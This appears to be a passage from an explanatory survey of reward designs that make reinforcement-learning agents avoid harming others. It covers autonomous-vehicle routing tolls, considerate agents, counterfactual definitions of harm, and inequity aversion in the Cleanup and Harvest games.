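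The group compared six rewards in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). They simulated an hour of traffic in the small Hungarian town of Csömör, with 1,200 drivers and three routes for each journey. All the drivers were human for the first 1,000 days. The researchers then replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles, each with its own deep Q-network. The vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the humans' habits stayed fixed, and then both humans and vehicles adapted for another 2,000 days.

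The table compares travel times at the end with those before the vehicles arrived, averaged over three runs.

| Behaviour | What the vehicle's reward tells it to do | Automated vehicles | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Minimise its own time | 4.57% shorter | 0.70% longer | 0.96% shorter |
| Social | Minimise its own time and everyone's average, weighted equally | 4.21% shorter | 0.66% longer | 0.87% shorter |
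| Collaborative | Minimise its own time and its group's average, weighted equally | 4.28% shorter | 0.71% longer | 0.86% shorter |
| Competitive | Minimise twice its own time minus the humans' average | 4.59% shorter | 0.75% longer | 0.93% shorter |
| Altruistic | Minimise everyone's average | 23.06% longer | 0.27% shorter | 7.06% longer |
| Malicious | Maximise the humans' average | 36.29% longer | 5.43% longer | 15.12% longer |

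Selfish vehicles slightly harmed human drivers by filling the best routes. On one journey the researchers examined closely, some of these drivers moved to the longest of the three routes.

The social reward hardly changed this, probably because it used an average. Each vehicle's average covered traffic within five minutes before or after its start time, which would be around 200 drivers if departures were evenly spread. Delaying one of them by 20 seconds raises the average by only 0.1 seconds. Since the reward weights the average and the vehicle's own time equally, causing that delay would increase the vehicle's reward if it saved the vehicle more than 0.1 seconds. A marginal-cost toll would count the full 20 seconds.

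The altruistic reward has no such problem in principle, because whatever lowers the average also lowers the total. Yet altruistic vehicles made traffic worse overall than selfish ones did, so they must have failed to learn the behaviour being rewarded. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is difficult to learn. Each vehicle's reward depended on the choices of many others, most of which it could not influence.

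Malicious vehicles harmed humans far more, and themselves even more. On the journey the researchers examined, these vehicles took the longest route more often than the other kinds did. That route has priority at several junctions, so traffic on the other routes has to queue there. Humans on some other journeys, however, were unaffected or arrived sooner.

In a RouteRL test on part of Cologne's road network, however, 40 of 100 drivers became malicious automated vehicles, which arrived sooner while humans took longer. In another test, on Manhattan's network, automated vehicles were faster than humans under every reward tested, though their advantage was smaller when they made up 20% of traffic than when they made up 12.5%. This comparison does not show whether humans became slower than before.

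### Charging each vehicle for its own effect

Selfish vehicles can also harm others without gaining anything. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who choose between a short road, where they must yield at the end, and a slightly longer road with priority. Everyone does best when all 22 take the short road, and no driver can then gain by switching. Human drivers who did this averaged 53 seconds per trip. The researchers then replaced ten of the humans with selfish learning vehicles and tried seven algorithms. With five of these, the vehicles never settled on a route, and the remaining humans averaged between 66 and 72 seconds.

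Psarou and colleagues then added a marginal-cost charge on the same two roads. To calculate a vehicle's charge, they reran the day without that vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. With the three algorithms they tested, the humans' average travel time fell from 64–70 seconds to 51–52, and the vehicles' average also fell. The charge helped the vehicles find the best joint choice without changing what that choice was.

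The formula for this charge passes each driver's delay through a function that never rises above 1, so a three-second delay counts almost as much as a one-minute delay. The charge therefore depends more on how many drivers a vehicle delays than on how long they wait.

A two-road network where everyone wants the same outcome is also an easy case. The researchers tried the charge in the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the best routes for individuals differ from the best routes for traffic as a whole. Six of the ten automated vehicles arrived sooner than under the selfish reward, but the total travel time of all 111 drivers fell by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500, less than the variation between runs.

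The newest study from this group is larger and uses plain delays. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt in Germany and 523 in Provins in France. The human drivers learned for 300 days and then kept their habits. The automated vehicles trained for 10,000 days, followed by a 100-day test. Vehicle $i$ received the reward

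$$r_i = -e_i - \beta \sum_{j \neq i} \left(e_j - e_j^{-i}\right),$$

where $e_j$ is driver $j$'s travel time and $e_j^{-i}$ is what that time would have been without vehicle $i$. The table shows the results for Ingolstadt when 40% of the vehicles were automated, compared with the period before any were. The charged vehicles all had $\beta = 0.1$.

| Vehicles that paid the charge | Humans | Automated vehicles | Everyone | Extra simulations for the charges |
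|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter | 0 |
| All | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter | 4.14 million |
| The 40% with most influence on traffic | 1.25% longer | 3.78% shorter | 0.76% shorter | 1.66 million |
| The 10% with most influence | 1.50% longer | 3.78% shorter | 0.61% shorter | 0.42 million |
| A random 10% | 1.60% longer | 3.75% shorter | 0.54% shorter | 0.42 million |

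Charging every automated vehicle removed just over a third of the harm to humans. The charge does not seem to have made the vehicles noticeably worse off. Psarou and colleagues stress that the vehicles gained, but the gain was only 0.05 percentage points, and results varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points. It made the automated vehicles 1.3 points worse off and traffic as a whole 0.5 points worse off, so overall travel times were no better than with selfish vehicles. Overall times were also worse with $\beta$ at 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at 1 in Provins.

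This is surprising, because in theory the total travel time should be lowest when $\beta$ is 1. The reward then equals the total without the vehicle minus the total with it. The vehicle's route does not affect the first total, so the vehicle can raise its reward only by lowering the second. Noise is a likely reason for the poor results. The charge adds up small changes in over a thousand other travel times while hundreds of vehicles are still changing their routes, and a larger weight makes those fluctuations a larger part of what each vehicle learns from. Pigou's roads have no such fluctuations, so a designer cannot take the right weight for a learning agent directly from the theory of tolls.

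### Can a delay be traced to one driver?

One objection to these charges is that nobody can tell who caused a delay. Psarou and colleagues acknowledge that in dense traffic, other drivers could not distinguish one automated vehicle's effect from random variation. Many such effects can still add up to a measurable loss, as they did in Ingolstadt.

In a simulator, the researchers can remove one vehicle and rerun the day with every other choice unchanged. In Psarou and colleagues' example from the two-road network, car 3 would have arrived 21 seconds sooner without car 1 and 9.6 seconds sooner without car 5. Car 5 set out after car 3 but had priority where car 3 had to yield. The charge therefore applies to drivers who did nothing wrong, whereas some of GT Sophy's penalties depended on fault. This suits a toll, which is meant to change which road people choose rather than to punish them.

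Calculating charges by removing one vehicle at a time gives odd results when several vehicles cause the same delay. If two lorries side by side block both lanes of a road, removing either would let traffic pass, so each driver is charged for the whole delay. If the lorries instead block a single lane, one behind the other, removing either still leaves the lane blocked, so neither driver is charged. Each charge correctly measures the delay that one driver could have prevented alone, but the charges do not divide responsibility for the delay between the drivers, and they give those in the single lane no incentive to move.

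The method also takes a lot of computation. Psarou and colleagues needed more than 4 million extra simulations for about 414 automated vehicles over 10,000 training days. They reduced this number by charging only the vehicles whose route choice most affected total travel time. Charging the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit to humans and cut the extra simulations by about 40%, after counting the 800,000 runs needed to identify those vehicles.

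However, selective charging spreads the burden unevenly. When only the most influential 10% were charged, their journeys became 0.18% longer than before automation, while those of the uncharged automated vehicles became 4.21% shorter. Passengers in the charged vehicles lost time mainly because their routes happened to affect other people more.

A city cannot rerun a real day without one of its cars, so it would have to calculate the charges from a model. Psarou and colleagues argue that current simulators represent human route choices too roughly to train automated vehicles reliably, and the same weakness would affect charges calculated with them. A toll for each road requires less information, because the authority needs to know how much one more car slows that road at a given level of traffic, but not which driver delayed which.

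Such a toll cannot account for a car that cuts in too closely, because the delay depends on that particular manoeuvre. The courtesy term can handle this case, and with only two cars it is easier to see who delayed whom. But the robot must know what the other driver wants. Routing studies avoid that problem by assuming that every driver wants a shorter journey and that each second matters equally to all of them. Agents that share a kitchen or a workshop may have different tasks, and a few seconds' delay may matter less to them than losing a tool they will need later.

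## The considerate agent: counting other agents' future returns

An agent can harm others by the state in which it leaves the environment, even after it has finished its own task. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed a reward for this situation. One agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies and act only after it has finished. The learning agent cannot give the others instructions or incentives, so any consideration for them has to come from its own reward.

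### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

At every step except the last, the agent receives its own reward, $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. When it finishes in state $s'$, it also receives a term for the others' prospects:

$$r_{\text{last}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

Here $F(s')$ summarises the returns that other agents can expect from $s'$. The researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". If $\alpha_2$ is zero, the agent is an ordinary selfish learner, and if $\alpha_1$ is zero, it ignores its own reward. The researchers warn against misusing the method by making $\alpha_2$ negative, which would reward the agent for leaving others worse off.

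To calculate $F$, the designer supplies a set of possible value functions and gives each a probability. A value function $V$ gives the return someone can expect from each state. Each one can stand for a different agent or for a different guess about the same agent. There are three versions of $F$:

- the average, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$;
- the worst case, which is the lowest $V(s')$ among all the value functions with a probability above zero;
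- losses only, $\sum_V P(V)\min\{V(s'), V(s_0)\}$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the learning agent started.

In one experiment, six agents each want to play with a doll and then leave by their own entrance. A selfish agent takes the doll with it when it leaves. If the agent's reward includes the average of the others' future returns, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If the reward includes only the lowest of those returns, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If the reward counts only the losses it causes others, it puts the doll back where it found it, because any other place would be worse for one of the six.

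The three versions can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can leave a tool in one of three places, its own return is the same whichever it picks, and agents B, C and D are equally likely to need the tool next.

| Where the agent leaves the tool | B's return | C's return | D's return | Average | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it found it | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 | **4.67** |
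| Near B and C | 9 | 9 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 3.33 |

Averaging the other agents' returns lets B's and C's gains outweigh D's loss. Optimizing for the worst case helps D at the expense of B and C. Counting only losses gives the agent no credit for others' gains, so it leaves the tool where it was.

The losses-only version is a harm penalty in another form, because

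$$\min\{V(s'), V(s_0)\} = V(s_0) - \max\{0,\; V(s_0) - V(s')\}.$$

The agent cannot change $V(s_0)$, so without discounting only the second part affects its choices. That part has the same form as the courtesy term for automated cars, with the starting state as the baseline.

### Caring about some agents more than others

The designer can also set a separate coefficient for each of the other agents. In another experiment, the shortest path to an exit runs through agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The learning agent gives agent 3 the same weight as itself. When its coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden, and when the coefficient is 1, it walks around. When the coefficient is 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 points, and agent 3 has to take the longer path too.

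The fence makes sense under this reward because another walk through the garden would subtract 10 × 20 = 200 points, far more than the loss from the fence. But agent 3 bears part of that loss, like the third driver behind the courteous robot car.

A designer who doesn't know the others' returns can instead reward the agent for leaving them able to start their tasks. The paper represents each task as an "option", which consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states from which an agent can begin. The reward then counts the probability that the next agent can begin its task from $s'$. In a test with five possible successors, the agent had to store the key to a mail room in one of three places:

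| Weight on the others ($\alpha_2$) | Where the agent leaves the key | Successors who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest room | 40% |
| 5 | Second room | 80% |
| 25 | Distant common area | 100% |

The weight determines how many extra steps the agent will take to improve a successor's access. The agent loses 1 point per step, so at a weight of 5 it will take up to two extra steps to raise access from 40% to 80%, ignoring discounting. This version gives the same credit however far a successor has to walk, so it gives the agent no reason to keep that walk short.

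### What consideration costs the agent

In the kitchen experiments, the researchers compared the average version with a selfish agent and with a method based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues. That method also considers future tasks, but assumes that the learning agent will do them itself. Each table cell gives the number of extra steps the learning agent took, followed by the effect on the next agent.

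| Scenario | Selfish agent | Agent that assumes its successor is like itself | Agent that considers its successor's own abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0; cannot finish | 1; no delay | 1; no delay |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0; cannot finish | 1; cannot finish | 2; no delay |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0; cannot finish | 1; one step slower | 1; no delay |
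| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0; no change | 1; two steps faster | 1; two steps faster |

One or two extra steps were enough to prevent all the harm. But the researchers designed these scenarios to illustrate the method, and made the harm in each one easy to avoid. The results therefore don't show how often agents could avoid harm so easily elsewhere.

The world with the factory and its single key shows more clearly how the effort of helping grows with $\alpha_2$. When $\alpha_2$ rose above zero, the learning agent began to return the key on its way out, which took little effort and allowed the next agent to make a box. At higher values, it also carried materials to the factory for the next agent. This took a lot of effort for a small benefit, and the average reward of the two agents fell.

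The decline follows from the formula. Without discounting, an agent with both coefficients at 1 maximises the sum of the two returns. With a higher $\alpha_2$, it may give up more than 1 point of its own return to gain its successor 1 point, so the sum can only stay the same or fall.

### Why a change is not the same as a harm

Earlier methods for avoiding side effects did not count other agents' future returns. Some subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the current state and a reference state, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proposed measures of this difference that depend on which states the agent itself can still reach. Another method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change the agent's own ability to pursue a set of other goals.

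Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues count a change as a negative side effect only if it impedes someone. A penalty on every change would discourage an agent from turning on the oven, even though this saves the next agent two steps. It could also treat a cleaned kitchen and a disinfected one as almost the same, even though an agent with an allergy can cook only in the disinfected one. The method based on the agent's own abilities misses this difference because the learning agent has no allergy.

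Counting only harm to others also leaves the agent freer to pursue its own task, since it can rearrange anything nobody else will need. But the agent has to know who may need what, which a penalty on physical changes does not require.

### When the estimates are wrong

The agent needs a reasonable set of possible value functions for the other agents, with reasonable probabilities, but it doesn't need to know how many others there are or which actions they can take. In the experiments, the agent either knew the others' value function or had only a few to choose from. The paper acknowledges that inaccurate estimates could make the agent fail to accommodate others or actively harm them.

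The peanut scenario in effect tests what happens when an agent misjudges its successor. The agent that assumes its successor is like itself cleans the kitchen when it should disinfect it, so it uses an extra step and the successor still cannot cook.

Uncertainty is less of a problem if the designer includes the right possibility. Suppose an agent with both coefficients at 1 gives the allergy a 5% probability, and disinfecting takes one step more than cleaning. Under the average version, the agent would disinfect if the successor would lose more than 20 points by being unable to cook. Under the worst-case version, it would disinfect even if the probability were one in a million, as long as the allergic agent's prospects were the worst in the set. One far-fetched value function could therefore determine everything the agent does.

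The other agents' returns must also be on comparable scales. If one agent's returns are in the hundreds of points and another's are in single digits, the average will mostly reflect the first agent's return. The designer could adjust the coefficients to correct this, but the researchers note that appropriate values may be hard to find.

The agent might also never finish, because it receives the term for the others only on its last step. If that term is negative, it may put off finishing. Suppose the agent loses 1 point on each step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Its discounted loss from continuing forever is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If $\alpha_2$ is 10 and the successor will lose more than 10 points even in the best state the agent can leave, the agent does better by never finishing. The researchers prove that this cannot happen under the average version when there is no discounting, every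 step has a negative reward and the agent can finish.

### Why maximising expected return can still cause harm

An agent can take full account of someone's expected return and still harm them needlessly. Richens and colleagues demonstrate this with their two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

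$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the situation and $y$ the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to in this case. The utility $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Replacing the last term with $\max\{0, U(a,x,y) - U(\bar a,x,y^*)\}$ gives the benefit.

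| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Both treatments gain 30 percentage points, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the one that kills nobody. If the second treatment cured 81% of patients and killed 19%, the agent would choose it because its cure rate is one percentage point higher, even though 9.5% of patients would die who would have lived untreated.

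Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ is the agent's "harm aversion". In the 81% case, any $\lambda$ above about 0.11 makes the agent choose the first treatment. An agent with harm aversion $\lambda$ will cause one more unit of harm only if doing so brings at least $1+\lambda$ units of benefit.

The considerate agent that averages over others' returns has the same weakness, because a gain in one outcome can cancel a loss in another. The losses-only version does better, but its result can depend on when the agent finishes, as a calculation with the original two treatments shows. If survival is worth 1, a patient's prospects start at 0.5.

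- If the agent finishes right after the treatment, the first treatment has left nobody below 0.5. The second has reduced 20% of patients from 0.5 to 0, an average loss of 0.1. These losses match the harm in the table.
- If the agent finishes after the disease has run its course, 20% of patients are dead under either treatment. Both treatments then show a loss of 0.1, and the agent is penalised for deaths that the disease caused.

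The starting state tells the agent what a patient could expect, but not what would have happened to that patient without treatment.

### Harm aversion is not the same as caution

A designer might try to prevent harm by making the agent avoid risk. Richens and colleagues test this idea with an assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment. Its expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

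An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the safe $10 trade, however large the penalty, because that trade leaves Alice's original risk in place. It prefers to change the size of the investment or cancel it. A harm-averse assistant ignores losses that Alice would have suffered anyway and never reduces her expected return. With enough harm aversion, it makes the safe trade.

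The cautious assistant makes the same mistake as the racing agent that pulled over, because it treats every bad outcome as its own doing.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, for any reward that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best policy take needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent trains again in the changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would be at least as good for the person on average and do less expected harm. The proof requires that outcomes matter to the person, and not just which action the agent takes. It shows that such changes exist, but not that they are common. An ordinary reward may still be adequate if the environment stays much the same.

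Reducing harm can require only a small loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, the dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

### Two definitions and where they disagree

Comparing an action with its absence fails when something else would have caused the same loss, as it did with the two lorries in a single lane. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later, then by this comparison Alice has not harmed Bob.

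Richens and colleagues handle this by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Eve stole nothing because Alice had already taken Bob's clubs. If Alice had not taken them and Eve had still stolen nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern reach the same verdict in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by a different route. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

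1. The outcome is worse for that person than a default utility, the level of wellbeing that serves as the standard of comparison.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation changes the action and may keep other facts as they actually were, such as the fact that Eve stole nothing. The harm is "strict" if the person would also have been no worse off had the agent really taken the alternative.

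The definitions can disagree because one uses a default action and the other a default utility. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient who then has a rare and severe reaction. If prescribing the drug is standard practice, it is the natural default action, so the doctor did the same as the default and the harm is zero. With a default utility, the doctor has harmed the patient, even though the decision was reasonable.

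The paper also describes an automated car that detects a stationary car too late to give Bob, its driver, the ten seconds he is allowed for taking over. The automated car steers into a safety fence and injures him, but hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him. The table applies each definition to the three cases.

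| Case | Comparison with not acting | Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Default utility (*A Causal Analysis of Harm*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft just before another theft | No harm | Harm, if the effect on Eve is left out | Strict harm |
| Standard drug, rare reaction | Harm | No harm, if the drug is the default | Harm |
| Car steers into the fence | No harm | No harm if the default is to do nothing; harm if it is to alert Bob and he is right | Harm, but strict harm only if alerting Bob was an option and he is right |

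*A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing which effects to leave out, so a modeller can adjust the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition sometimes finds harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute for anything but simple models. They could not have applied the causal definition to their drug doses, which vary continuously. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion to the causal paper, uses the same test of causation to measure how much harm an action does.

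Neither definition specifies which default a designer should choose. In the example of two agents crossing a field, the definitions agree if both take fair overtaking as the standard, one by using it as A's default action and the other by using the 6 points it leaves B as the baseline.

Whether the baseline is a default action or a default utility matters more when accidents happen. A default utility protects B even if A did nothing unusual, while a default action spares A the penalty if it followed standard practice and was unlucky. The default action may be safer for training, because penalties for unavoidable collisions made racing agents timid.

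### Harm rates in reinforcement learning

Measuring harm from data is difficult because nobody can observe the same person both with and without an action. If 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated patients do, the treatment may have killed between 0% and 20% of the patients who received it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, conclude that an AI system's behaviour also gives only a range for how much harm it believes its decisions cause.

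Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate harm by adding an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. They define the harm rate as the share of people in a given state for whom an action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have:

$$HR(x;a,a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the person's state, and $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the outcomes under the chosen action and the reference action. A separate measure, the harm value, also counts how much worse the outcome is.

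In the paper's introductory example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Operating both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to 25%.

The researchers first estimate the harm rate for each decision in a set of past records and subtract $\beta$ times that rate from the recorded outcome. They then train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. The algorithm needs no changes, so a designer could use other algorithms that learn from past records.

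The estimate depends on $\rho$, the assumed correlation between a person's two outcomes. In one version, where both outcomes follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the average outcome in that state, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if $\rho$ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5 and 13% if it is 0.9. The data cannot show which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

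In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, their method did less harm than a policy that ignored harm, a random policy and the policy that generated the data. Only the policy that ignored harm had better outcomes. The researchers then applied the method to 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible treatments. The table gives their estimates for $\rho = 0$. Higher outcomes are better.

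| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned, $\beta = 3$ | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned, $\beta = 5$ | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Learned, $\beta = 7$ | 5.095 | 6.5% |

Li and colleagues describe the outcomes as comparable to those of the policy that ignored harm, but they were 12% to 16% lower, a much larger loss than in the aripiprazole model. The check on $\rho$ is also incomplete. The paper reports a harm rate of 26.8% for the policy that ignored harm at every value of $\rho$, although under the formula the rate depends on $\rho$.

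Li and colleagues study harm to people affected by one decision-maker, not harm between agents. They assume the patients are independent, so one patient's treatment never affects another's outcome. Richens and colleagues say their definition can be extended to several agents, but their examples also mostly concern one agent and the person it affects.

A designer could treat another agent's reward as the outcome $Y$ and penalise actions that reduce it. With a simulator, they could run the same episode with both actions, as the routing studies did when they removed one car at a time, instead of assuming a value for $\rho$. But the harm rate compares outcomes only at the step when the agent acts. An agent that leaves with the only key would have a harm rate of zero at that step, because its successor has not yet tried to open the factory.

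## Cleanup and Harvest: giving agents a dislike of unequal outcomes

To penalise harm, a designer has to estimate what another agent would have got otherwise. A simpler approach, which doesn't need that estimate, is to penalise each agent for the gaps between its own reward and the others'. But these gaps don't measure harm, because one can open without anyone causing it, and an agent can close one by harming whoever is ahead. Hughes and colleagues tested the approach in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with five agents that could see only the area around them.

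### The rules of the two games

An apple is worth 1 point in both games, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, the apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river. On each step there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. To clean, an agent has to leave the orchard and fire a cleaning beam at the waste, for which it gets no reward.

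In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows on an empty site depends on how many apples are within two squares. The chance is 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in an isolated patch gains 1 point, and everyone loses the apples the patch would have grown.

Agents in both games also carry the fining beam. An agent loses nothing if it misses, but if it hits, it loses 1 point and its target loses 50, a combined loss equal to the value of 51 apples.

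In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch bare harms the others by almost any baseline. In Cleanup, how much an agent harms the others by refusing to clean depends on the baseline. They lose only the apples it eats compared with a game without it, but much more compared with a game in which it did its share of the cleaning. A harm penalty that used the agent's absence as its baseline would therefore give it little reason to clean, whereas a penalty on unequal rewards applies as soon as the free rider has eaten more than the cleaners.

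### The inequity-aversion reward

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequity aversion in 1999 to explain why people in experiments give up money to make outcomes fairer. Hughes and colleagues adapted it to games with many steps. Agent $i$ receives

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\cdot\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\cdot\text{ahead}_i^t,$$

where

$$\text{behind}_i^t = \sum_{j:\,e_j^t>e_i^t}\frac{e_j^t-e_i^t}{N-1}, \qquad \text{ahead}_i^t = \sum_{j:\,e_j^t<e_i^t}\frac{e_i^t-e_j^t}{N-1}.$$

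The first term, $r_i^t$, is the agent's own reward at step $t$. The second penalizes the agent for being behind, which the researchers compare to envy. It adds up how far ahead each better-off agent is, divides by the number of other agents and multiplies by $\alpha$. The third, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the agent for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

The comparison uses smoothed rewards, because agents eat their apples at different times:

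$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ and a second constant, $\lambda$, together set how quickly old rewards fade. Without this smoothing, an agent would count as ahead only at the moment it ate.

The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The invented example below applies these weights to a one-step game in which A, B and C have returns of 10, 6 and 2. The last two columns show what happens if C then fines A.

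| Agent | Return | Score under the formula | Return after the fine | Score after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7 | −40 | −40 − 5 × 43.5 = −257.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 − 5 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = −4.1 | 6 | 6 − 0.05 × 25.5 = 4.7 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 5 × 6 = −28 | 1 | 1 − 5 × 2.5 − 0.05 × 20.5 = −12.5 |

Total welfare falls from 18 to −33, yet C's score rises by more than 15 points. With $\beta$ at 0.05, C gains by firing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.58. A selfish agent in C's position would not fire, because it would lose a point and gain no apples.

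Smoothing increases the penalty for being ahead, which looks negligible in this example. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, a new apple would add 1 to the agent's smoothed reward on the first step, 0.95 on the next, and 20 in total. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stayed ahead of everyone would lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 point in penalties for that apple, the same amount it gained by collecting it.

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

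Selfish learners failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, when all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return rose. A dislike of being behind did not help. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty for inequality fastest by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. Fining an agent may discourage what it is doing, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

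In Harvest, unlike in Cleanup, a dislike of being behind helped much more than a dislike of being ahead, even when only one agent in five disliked being behind. That agent fined others for taking too much, and the apples lasted longer. A dislike of being ahead brought only a small improvement, since the penalty depended on a constantly changing arrangement of apples and was a poor guide to which ones to leave.

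The group lost so many points to fines that Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient". The agent that fired was responding to a gap in rewards and had no measure of the damage to the orchard. Its fines protected the apples because the agents with higher rewards tended to be the ones that overharvested.

A simpler experiment separates the two motives. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the one on the left has twice as many apples. The agent on the right can press a button that removes all its neighbour's uneaten apples. Pressing it gains the agent no apples and protects nothing. Selfish agents did not press the button, but agents that disliked being behind did.

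In both games, the benefit also disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. An agent that overharvests loses apples much later, so it has trouble learning that overharvesting caused the loss, whereas the penalty or fine arrives almost at once.

In the more recent *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents in a version of Harvest with the same fines. The group did badly, with an average return of −1,935, because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In the invented example, A is far behind the other two after the fine and has the strongest motive to fire, which suggests why several envious agents may do worse than one.

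### Gaps that nobody caused

Inequity aversion treats a lower reward as unfair whatever the reason for it. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-agent version of Harvest with a time-out beam. Five agents received 0.5 points per apple and the other five received 1.5, so the first five fell behind even when all ten behaved alike. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others.

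Demir and colleagues suggest comparing each agent with its own record:

$$\text{standing}_i = \frac{e_i - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the agent's current smoothed reward, and $L_i$ and $H_i$ are its lowest and highest so far. An agent with a smoothed reward of 3 in a range from 0 to 4 counts as equal to one with 9 in a range from 0 to 12. The researchers combined this change with a separate weight for each agent and with local exchange of information. With these changes, both groups harvested, and they fired less than under the original reward.

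The correction might also hide real exploitation. An agent that always cleans, and whose smoothed reward has never exceeded two apples' worth, would look fully well off whenever it reached two again. The experiments covered agents with different rewards or abilities, but not agents that had learned to expect little reward.

Smoothed rewards can also mislead because they reflect only past rewards. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten seems ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a strong dislike of being ahead, the agents stopped eating. The researchers therefore added an estimate of each agent's future return to the comparison.

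### Social value orientation: aiming for a ratio

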